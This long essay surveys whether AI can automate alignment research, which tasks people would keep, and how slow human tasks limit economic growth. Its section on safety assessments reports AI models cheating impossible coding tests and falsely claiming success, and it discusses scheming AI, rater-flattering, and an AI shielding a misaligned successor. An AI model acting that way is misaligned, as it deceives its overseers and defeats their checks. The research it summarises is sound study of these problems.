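In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the results, and Carlsmith thinks they have a fairly good record of answering them. Scientists keep correcting their ideas through experiments. Mathematicians have dependable ways of checking arguments, so he counts mathematics as normal science too. He finds work harder to evaluate in fields that have little of either, such as economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments.

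People can check conceptual research only by thinking about it and arguing over it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. A forecast for 2050 will turn out right or wrong, but anyone who has to act on it now can't wait to find out. Carlsmith would not count relativity as conceptual research in this sense, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

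Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. Another laboratory can check this result by repeating the experiment. Other alignment research is conceptual. It includes working out how an AI far more capable than any existing one might go wrong, or deciding whether a mixed collection of evidence shows that a model is safe.

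If people can't judge the work, an AI trained on their approval may learn to flatter their biases or cheat on the evaluation. People may also not know what to make of its answers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, partly because the AI only has to match the best human researchers, so at first nobody has to judge the work of a superintelligence. He would automate experimental work first, then use a great deal of it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work.

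Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge what AI produces, might make it possible to hand over work whose results are hard to check. Its methods include splitting a question into parts and having two AIs argue opposite sides. Researchers could test these methods on questions whose answers they know. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether readers find more of them with AI help.

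Carlsmith doubts that these methods can always make up for a lack of expertise. Untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, however carefully it was divided up. People could also study the AI instead of its output. If they can check physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train the AI on problems of difficulty one and see whether its skill carries over to difficulty two. If it does, that would be some evidence that the skill also carries over to difficulty three.

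In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too, because researchers may not be measuring what they think they are. Carlsmith replied that much alignment research is comparable to biology and physics, where people have judged work reasonably well. His reply is convincing where later experiments can expose a bad measurement before it does much harm.

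### Ten studies that share a mistake

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute doubt that this would happen in time. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. Before using a new AI, its developers would need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim).

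The paper calls a task "crisp" if it has a clear standard of success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it lacks one and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write a rule for it. The paper raises concerns about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which people tend to misjudge in systematic ways.

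A safety assessment involves at least two tasks whose results are hard to check. One is judging how much an AI's behaviour in tests, such as its honesty in artificial scenarios, reveals about its behaviour in real situations. Researchers have to rely on such tests because they cannot put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. The other task is combining many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

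Suppose ten studies each look for signs of scheming in an AI and find none. Before the studies, the AI seemed equally likely to be scheming or harmless. A harmless AI would pass every study, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this AI is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how such models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming AI would pass every time. The chance that this AI is scheming is then about 9%, and even a thousand more studies based on the same theory would not bring it below 9%.

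Studies by AI might share more mistakes than studies by people, because copies of a model have the same training. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI might also make mistakes that a person would not. The paper's example is an AI that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal to the model being tested that researchers are testing it for scheming.

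The paper cites some errors by models from early 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These failures were easy to spot because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible. People judging an AI more capable than any before it would not have that advantage, and if they were too optimistic, they might discover the mistake only after the AI had caused a catastrophe.

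People also share assumptions and misjudge evidence, so leaving the work to them would not remove the problem. Developers can also test an AI in ways they can't test a person, by running it thousands of times on old research questions, measuring how often its mistakes coincide, and giving less weight to its agreement with itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, including one in which an AI hides errors in a set of papers and reviewers use AI to look for them. These points are a strong answer to doubts about individual studies but a weaker one to doubts about the overall assessment, because an error rate measured on questions with known answers may not hold for an AI unlike any that people have studied.

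### Are institutions the bottleneck?

Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, because more capable AI would make the research more productive just as the danger grew. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, disputes this. It argues that structural barriers hold the research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. On this view, a company could have a million excellent artificial researchers but nobody with both the time to understand their findings and the authority to delay a product because of them.

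The best evidence for a reply comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, including deception. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. The 28 researchers in the comparison group each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the fault in question. Where an organisation can already measure a fault, better AI seems to lead fairly directly to better alignment research.

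The experiment covered only faults that a benchmark or an automated audit could measure, and the paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas than the 28 participants. So the results answer the structural objection for "number go up" tasks but don't show that a company could absorb a year of conceptual findings in a week. An AI could help prepare for that by drafting procedures and training reviewers, but people would still have to give the reviewers the power to say no.

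### What changes if the AI is aligned?

Carlsmith and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* both discuss a world in which nobody can assume that the AI is aligned. If people can assume that it is, its work is much easier to evaluate. Carlsmith compares this with a manager whose review of a program would catch innocent mistakes but not ones the programmer deliberately hid. If the manager has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding anything, the review is good enough. An aligned AI would also point out the step it was least sure of and mention the experiments that failed.

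People could therefore hand over many tasks that they can't check but the AI can, such as translating a contract into a language they don't read or summarising 5,000 papers. They already rely on honest professionals for such work. They would need evidence that the AI was competent, which they could get by testing it on cases where they knew the right answer.

Honest mistakes would remain, but flawed training is a harder problem because the AI may not know about it. Suppose developers trained an AI on people's ratings of philosophical arguments, and the raters had unwittingly favoured confident, elegant ones. The AI might sincerely try to write good arguments but have a mistaken idea of what makes an argument good, and if asked whether it was sure, it would honestly say yes.

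People also disagree about what counts as a good answer. Two philosophers may both think a paper on animal rights is excellent, while only one accepts its conclusion. Carlsmith thinks philosophers agree more about which work is good than about the answers to the big questions. An AI could write such a paper, but a reader who rejected its premises would have little reason to accept its conclusion just because the AI was honest.

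| Task | How people can check the result | What could still go wrong with an aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | The theorem may not say what people meant |
| Summary of 5,000 papers | Experts read a sample | Honest mistakes outside the sample |
| Biology experiment | Another laboratory repeats it | Honest mistakes until somebody repeats it |
| Business strategy | The company sees the results years later | Honest mistakes, which are hard to tell from bad luck |
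| Argument in ethics | People think and debate | Flawed training, and disputes over the premises |
| Safety assessment of a new AI | Researchers test it in artificial situations | Mistakes shared by all the tests |

The assumption therefore makes the most difference to the summary, which would otherwise take a lot of reading to check, and almost none to the formal proof, which required no trust anyway. For the safety assessment, it removes the risk that the AI doing the research will protect a misaligned successor, but the ten studies could still share a mistake.

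### The limit of human attention

Even when people can judge the work, they may not have time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats a task as a series of decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants and has to be told. The person also spends time checking the results, correcting mistakes and dividing up the work. This gives:

human effort = (n + v + c + d) × E

Here E is the number of decisions, n is the fraction that are novel, and v, c and d are the average effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up. The unit of effort is the effort of specifying one novel decision.

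The main result is that a better AI reduces the human effort needed per decision (the bracket), but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. In one simulation, 30% of the decisions were novel and people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision. A much more capable AI that caught most of its own mistakes reduced this to 0.36. Human effort would stop growing with the task only if all four terms in the bracket were zero.

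The paper also calculates how often a person must check the AI's work. To have at least an 80% chance that no mistake has occurred since the last check, the person must check every four decisions if the AI gets 95% of them right, and every 22 if it gets 99% right. By the same formula, an AI that gets 99.9% right needs checking every 223 decisions.

The paper acknowledges that its assumptions make effort proportional to the size of the task, and some of those assumptions look doubtful for an AI able to do its designers' work. One is that the AI doesn't learn during a task, whereas AI designers do. If learning made the chance that a decision is novel fall in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, a person would have to specify about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 and only 8.2 in a task of 2,000. The paper says its model is most likely to fail because of such learning.

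It also assumes that people must inspect a fixed share of the output. A reviewer who finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen items can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the batch is wrong, whether the batch contains 10,000 items or ten million. But sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous mistake, and it doesn't work if the reviewer can't recognise mistakes.

Specifying what one wants may be harder to avoid than checking the result. In the paper's example, someone asks an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request seems complete until the AI proposes an app of doubtful legality, or one that will collapse after six months. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal, so even an AI that never made a mistake would have to keep asking questions.

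The people who screen scientific papers are already short of time. Researchers share papers on the website arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators decide which to accept. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. There used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, but AI has made that limit much less clear. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. According to Gault (2026), the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a fairly small group of authors was sending many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks.

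The cap did not stop the growth. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Submissions might have risen further without the cap, so one month is little evidence of whether the cap works. At this volume, even a ten-minute look at each paper would take moderators about 7,000 hours a month, the working time of about 44 full-time staff.

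Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, rather than to how much research is done. She points out that the cap applies to everyone, although a few authors cause most of the trouble, and that a business selling fake papers can rotate the names it submits under. She proposes that authors attach their data and a record of how they did the work, and that machines check whether the statistics follow from the data. Such checks could save moderators a great deal of time. But a correct paper may still not be worth reading, and people disagree about which papers are. Avasthi, for example, welcomes small, unfinished results that arXiv would consider too insubstantial.

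An aligned AI could also give people less to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI could periodically distil a large body of research into a few new studies that convey as much as possible of the original findings. A separate AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the research they preserved. Reviewers could examine ten studies closely instead of skimming 10,000, though a mistake shared by all 10,000 would probably appear in the ten too.

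## Which tasks would people keep for themselves?

After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether people would go on playing chess or sponsoring championships. He hoped that a person and a computer together would at least beat a computer alone. For some years they did, but it is no longer clear that the person adds anything. Chess between people thrived anyway, and by 2022 it was more popular than at any time since the early 1970s.

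The economist Daniel Susskind has considered what paid work would remain if machines could do every useful task more productively than people. He argues that some might remain even if nobody preferred human workers, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose the footballer Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter. He should still leave knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, the owners of an AI that was better than people at everything might have more valuable uses for it than some of the things people do. Suppose a bank of chips can solve 100 engineering problems or translate 100 contracts in a day, while a person can solve one problem or translate ten contracts. If the chips translate ten contracts, ten engineering problems go unsolved, but if the person translates them, only one does. Comparative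 advantage leaves work for people only while chips are scarce, and Susskind warns that the work may not pay enough to live on.

His other reasons are that people may prefer a human to do the work, or may believe that a human ought to do it.

### Wanting a person

A visitor to the Sistine Chapel admires the ceiling, but also the fact that a man painted it. Sports fans want to see someone do what hardly anyone else can, so Susskind expects a race between two robots to interest them far less than one between the best human athletes. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel distress as well as recognise it. Susskind thinks machines are already good at recognising emotions but have made no progress towards feeling them.

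He also thinks professionals overestimate how much their clients value personal contact. Many people who used to deal with a friendly cashier or accountant mainly wanted their groceries or a finished tax return, and now use a machine for both.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that AI has gone well and that machines do almost everything better and more cheaply than people. He expects close to full unemployment, with a few exceptions. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he gives priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples of jobs where customers may insist on a human being. According to a review by Chace, Bostrom thinks some customers might want a worker who is conscious or has moral status, but that conscious machines could then take these jobs too.

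Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly superficial problem. He calls it "shallow redundancy", as opposed to "deep redundancy", in which unpaid effort becomes pointless as well (Hammerton, 2024). Nobody would need to exercise, for example, if tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept. Even raising one's own children might become pointless. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom says that if a perfect AI substitute were available, parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did the job themselves.

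In the interview with Bi, he replies that part of a relationship's value lies in its being between these two people, so replacing a parent with a superior robot would destroy that part even if the child never noticed. This gives a mother good reason to keep putting her ten-year-old to bed herself, but less reason to change every nappy, because she can hand over many of the chores and keep the relationship.

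### What people will pay

Alex Imas, an economist in Chicago, has tried to measure some of these preferences. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes an experiment with Kristof Madarasz in which participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a randomly chosen group of people would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

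In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for printed pictures. The researchers varied what they told bidders about how much AI had gone into a picture and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made pictures but only 21% to that of AI-generated ones. Bidders seemed to feel that somebody could always produce another AI picture, whatever they were told about the number of copies.

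Suppose a picture sold in many copies would fetch $100 whether a person or an AI made it. A single copy would then fetch $144 if a person made it and $121 if an AI did, so the human version would be worth 19% more. An artist could not live on that difference if the AI version cost almost nothing to make. The real difference may be larger or smaller, since Imas's essay does not give the starting bids or the number of bidders. The experiment also measured how much people value having the only copy, which is not the same as how much they value human work. Art is probably a favourable case, because few people would pay extra for exclusivity in work such as tax preparation.

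Companies provide rougher evidence. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more staff for each café. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. But a company can also regret automating a task because it did so badly.

Imas expects jobs of this kind to grow. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, compared with less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, he argues, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the human being is part of what the customer buys. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and worship, and says this sector already employs nearly 50 million people in the United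 States. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Trammell objects in a comment under the essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer. If wealth alone created demand for performers, they should receive a large share of everyone's spending, but their share is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because inventors keep giving people other things to buy.

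The figure of 50 million jobs has another weakness. Parents who pay for a nursery today have no robot to compare it with, so their spending doesn't show whether they want a human or just competent childcare. Imas's experiments avoid this problem because bidders could get an AI picture instead, but the experiments cover only a tiny part of what people buy.

### Consent, office and blame

A drug trial needs human bodies, because the researchers want to know what the drug does to them, and it needs the volunteers' consent. An AI might explain the risks better than most doctors do, and it could predict with great accuracy who would agree, but predicting that a woman would say yes does not give anybody permission to inject her. Parents can consent for a small child, and a court could conceivably give an AI similar authority over somebody in a coma, but consent for a competent adult counts only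 if that adult gives it.

The law gives the offices of judge and legislator to people. Susskind collects several arguments for keeping it that way. Some philosophers think only humans can make moral judgments, and others think only humans can be responsible for them. John Tasioulas adds that when one person judges another, there is a kind of solidarity between them because both are rational beings.

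The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks. If a doctor's mistake injures a patient, the patient usually wants compensation, and an insurer can pay it whether the doctor was a person or a program. Companies already pay damages, although they are not people. It is unclear, though, what it would mean to punish a program that its owner can copy, whereas voters can remove a minister who lied to them, and the threat of losing office may keep other ministers honest.

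Susskind tests all such arguments by asking whether they depend on results. Some people might want a human judge because human beings can explain their decisions. A good AI might explain its decisions better, since experts who have to justify a judgment often end up appealing to instinct. But if people want a human judge because they think only a human being has the right to send another to prison, no improvement in AI would remove their objection. Susskind doubts that many people would hold this view whatever the consequences. If human judges wrongly convicted 400 of every 10,000 people they sent to prison, and an AI only ten, anyone who insisted on human judges would have to accept 390 more innocent people in prison.

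### Waiting for permission

When people keep the right to approve something, everyone else on the project has to wait for them. The waits in medicine are fairly well known because regulators publish their deadlines.

| Permission | Usual limit or actual time |
|---|---|
| First test of a new drug in people, United States | The regulator has 30 days to object |
| Ethics committee's opinion on a health study, Britain | Up to 60 days |
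| Decision on a new kind of drug after its trials, United States | About 12 months, or 8 for a priority drug |
| Emergency authorisation of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, United States | 3 weeks |

Even with the most capable AI that Hebenstreit and colleagues consider, people verify ethics applications and give the final approval. The AI fills in the forms and predicts what the committee will ask for. In their example, AI cut a three-year project to 3.6 months. If the project also needed two months for ethics approval that could not be shortened, AI would cut the total from 38 months to 5.6. The speed-up would fall from 10-fold to 6.8-fold, and ethics approval would take more than a third of the new total.

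The vaccine shows that much of the usual wait is not essential. Some of it is time reviewers spend reading, which AI could help with, and some is time in a queue, which more or faster reviewers could shorten. In 2025 the US regulator began offering selected companies a decision within one to two months. Other delays exist to give people time. If a government agency gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, reading faster at the agency does not help a farmer who hears about the proposal in week seven.

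### Prescriptions in Utah

A government can also loosen its restrictions on AI in stages, as Utah did for medical prescriptions during 2026. Prescribing normally requires a licence, which an AI cannot hold. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry.

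In January the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class alone, and after that they review a random sample of about 10%. A renewal costs the patient $4.

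Doctors on the state's licensing board objected. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement so late. It also strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day.

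Instead, the state added three more pilots in October. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month, and its AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

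For the patient, the important change comes after the 100th case. Until then, a physician looks at each request before the patient gets a cream. From the 101st patient to the 500th, the physician still reviews every decision, but only afterwards, so the patient doesn't have to wait. Checking decisions afterwards keeps most of the supervision, but it only works when a decision can be reversed. It suits prescribing an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, but wouldn't suit removing a kidney.

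The early stages provide less assurance than they seem to. If a physician finds no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and after 100 acne patients it could be as high as about 3%. Random checks give more assurance over time because they accumulate. If Doctronic's AI made 100,000 renewals and physicians found no serious mistakes in a random sample of 10,000, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.03%.

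### Choosing goals

An aligned AI tries to do what people want, so people still have to decide what they want. Suppose a town has to choose whether to turn a field into a park or a car park. An AI could design both, estimate how each would affect traffic, and forecast the result of a referendum to within a percentage point. But the forecast would not give the mayor the authority to start building, because the residents would not have voted. They might also change their minds during the campaign.

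People can delegate goals as well as work. A couple who ask an AI to surprise them with a holiday let it choose the destination, but they decided to leave that choice open, and they can cancel the trip.

Bostrom thinks people with no needs left to meet could also invent goals, which he calls artificial purpose. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he gives the example of a golfer who wants to get the ball into 18 holes, but only with a golf club. A robot that dropped the ball into each hole would not achieve the golfer's goal. Other people can also give someone a purpose. A friend who asks a guest for a speech at her wedding probably wants the guest to have thought about her, so an AI's speech might disappoint her however good it was.

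Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that sport would survive in Bostrom's world. If scientists could calculate from people's genes and training exactly how much they would ever lift, there would be little point in holding a weightlifting contest. The objection is good for weightlifting but weaker for chess or football, where players have to respond to each other. It also concerns a world far more advanced than one with designer-level AI. An AI at that level could not predict a lifter's limit so exactly unless biology made such a prediction possible.

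### What nobody can do for someone else

Some tasks are meant to change the person who does them, so they lose their point when somebody else does them. A robot cannot fast on a believer's behalf. An AI can translate every letter a man receives from his Italian cousins, but he will not learn Italian that way.

Mathematicians have argued that much of their own work is like this. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving them as the aim, when it was only ever "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

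In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying them until they could be taught to students. An AI company can now announce an answer before anybody has done this. The medallists fear that a flood of such answers could spoil areas of mathematics that would have produced new ideas. They also point out that supervisors often give a student a problem because working on it develops the student's skills.

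The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), however, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections will seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of symmetries, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Understanding what an AI produces may likewise take "a village of mathematicians".

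Nguyen's village is still made up of people, so he and the medallists agree that understanding has to happen in human heads. They disagree about whether a supply of ready answers helps or harms that understanding. A published proof can teach a great deal, and a student can still attempt a problem that an AI has solved. But universities reward people for being first, and a young mathematician may not get a job by rediscovering what a machine found last year. That part of the harm comes from how universities hire, which they could change.

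Understanding can be slow even with an excellent teacher. If a specialist needed a month to absorb each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October batch, one person would need 31 years to absorb them all, while 372 specialists could do it in a month. An AI could shorten the month by explaining well. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom says that to spare a person from studying altogether, a machine would have to read the connections between their brain cells, work out what they encode, and alter perhaps billions of them without damaging anything else. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence.

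An engineer can use a theorem to check whether a bridge will stand without following the proof, and so can another AI. Research as a whole would wait for people to understand the results only where they insisted on it.

Some mathematicians will insist on thinking through their ideas themselves. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, according to The Next Web. In the full remark, which the University of Edinburgh quotes without naming him, he compares ideas to children and says he would not want AI to educate children.

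### How long would these reasons last?

People do prefer human work for some tasks, but few of these preferences are absolute. Susskind doubts that patients will always choose a human doctor, however much better the AI becomes. Tastes can also reverse, and he imagines listeners admiring a piece of music because no human could have written it. Bostrom wonders whether the feeling that people should spend their time with each other is just a habit of older generations. The host who interviewed him on a podcast has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with the host than with an AI, but she doesn't prefer all of her other friends to the AI.

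A preference for human work also lasts only if buyers can recognise that work. If they cannot tell a handmade print from an AI one, dishonest sellers will charge the handmade price for AI prints, and buyers will eventually stop paying extra. Live performance, sport and nursing are safer because the customer can see who is doing the work.

Some legal barriers are much harder to remove than others. Utah eased one for a single company through an agreement. To put an AI in the US House of Representatives, Americans would have to amend the Constitution, which requires members to be citizens at least 25 years old. An amendment normally needs the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Laws that protect a profession's income seem likely to be relaxed sooner than laws about who may govern, because patients gain from cheaper prescriptions, while voters may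 not see what they would gain from an AI legislator.

Competition puts the most pressure on companies to automate where customers care only about the result. A delivery company that kept human route planners out of loyalty, for example, would lose business to one that did not. Armies face even more pressure, because an officer who has to approve every shot may be too slow to stop a missile. Governments could agree to keep people in charge, but each would have to trust the others to comply. Competition favors keeping people where customers are paying for a person to do the work, so a café that replaced its staff would lose customers to one that kept them.

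People are most likely to keep the tasks where an AI's success would not give them what they wanted. However capable it becomes, an AI cannot understand a proof for a student, run a marathon for a runner, or consent for a competent adult. Friendship and family are nearly as safe from automation, as long as people care who the other person is. The case for keeping human judges holds only for people who would accept worse verdicts, and there may not be many of them once AI verdicts are much better.

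People would also keep the task of choosing goals, but it may not take much time. A company's directors could spend a month debating what the company is for, or take ten seconds to approve whatever their AI proposes. They would have the same legal authority in both cases. Competition would favour the quick approval, at least where the AI's proposals had usually turned out well.

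## How much would a few slow or human tasks hold back everything else?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he conceded that automating 99% of the work behind scientific and technological progress might matter far less than automating all of it, because the last 1% could hold up the rest. For example, an AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator. He admitted that he had not shown how AI would get every step done quickly.

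He replied that full automation might only have to cover a few activities. If AI could make ever better computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing, these could supply one another with energy, materials and computing power, even if the rest of the economy moved slowly. Whether that would be enough depends on how well an abundance of one thing can make up for a shortage of another, a question economists have studied for decades.

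### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries which quickly become more efficient, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly grow. Hairdressers work little faster than they did a century ago, but their pay has to keep up with other jobs or too few people would cut hair. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with food and take up a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

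Suppose people in a village want exactly one haircut with every loaf of bread, and each takes an hour of work. A new oven cuts the work on a loaf to 36 seconds. A loaf and a haircut together now take just over one hour instead of two, so the village can have almost twice as many of both. But it now spends 99% of its working time on haircuts, so by Amdahl's law, applied here to an economy, an even better oven would add almost nothing.

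Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI and conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have improved only modestly, partly because physics limits how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into electricity. In their model, growth can explode once AI does every research task, but not if people still do some essential tasks that other tasks can't easily replace.

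In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do each year, so the automated share approaches 100%. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks become so expensive compared with everything else.

The cost disease has some historical support. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across American industries had slowed overall productivity growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which hypothesis to test. The example is evidence that such bottlenecks have mattered, but it is weaker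 evidence that this one would last, because a designer-level AI could also choose the hypothesis.

### What the last 1% is worth

The elasticity of substitution, used earlier to measure how well research labour could replace chips, can also measure how well more of one task makes up for less of another. In the village it is zero, because extra bread is useless without a haircut. If it is between zero and one, extra bread helps, but no amount can make up for having no haircuts. If it is above one, people could do without haircuts given enough bread.

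Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes. Let s be the share of spending that now goes on those tasks, and σ the elasticity, which must be below one. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If s is 99%, the first bracket is 100. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, so output rises 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.2 the exponent is a quarter, and output only about triples.

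| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software in the United States) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all paid labour) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate. They take half of paid labour as a rough stand-in for all the work people could do remotely on a computer. With these figures, even an unlimited amount of such work would raise output by only about a fifth.

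These figures can be much too low, because the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. If that were true in the village, the bakers would sit idle and the village would gain nothing from the new oven. Output nearly doubles there only because bakers become hairdressers. Suppose that everybody AI replaced in the 99% moved to the remaining 1% and did that work as well as the people already there. With 100 times as many workers on those tasks, output would rise about 316-fold at an elasticity of 0.2, instead of 3.2-fold. The threefold figure therefore suits a bottleneck that extra workers cannot relieve, such as a drug trial with five years of follow-up. It is far too low for a task like looking after elderly people, which many of the displaced workers could learn.

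Jones and Tonetti also give examples of tasks that people might keep doing for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people kept 5% of tasks forever, output would rise as AI took over the other 95%, then grow only as fast as people got better at the 5%. Workers would end up with nearly all the income, since everything else would be almost free.

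In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Real incomes can't be infinite, but the result shows that nothing in the model limits growth once the last human task is automated. The authors warn that their numbers are preliminary.

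### Work that growth can leave behind

Some slow tasks may not hold anything back. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if it gets more of that work or the work becomes ever more valuable. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising excessively. His suggested bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges.

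Judging seems a doubtful example of supplementary work, since a larger economy has more contracts to dispute, and a company may have to wait for a court to decide who owns the land before it can build a factory. But many of the tasks that people would keep because customers want a human, such as live music, probably are supplementary, since an economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of string quartets.

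Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He proves that AI then ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, because a fixed number of people could not keep up as everything else grows. Output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does science, but it does not explode unless computing power does.

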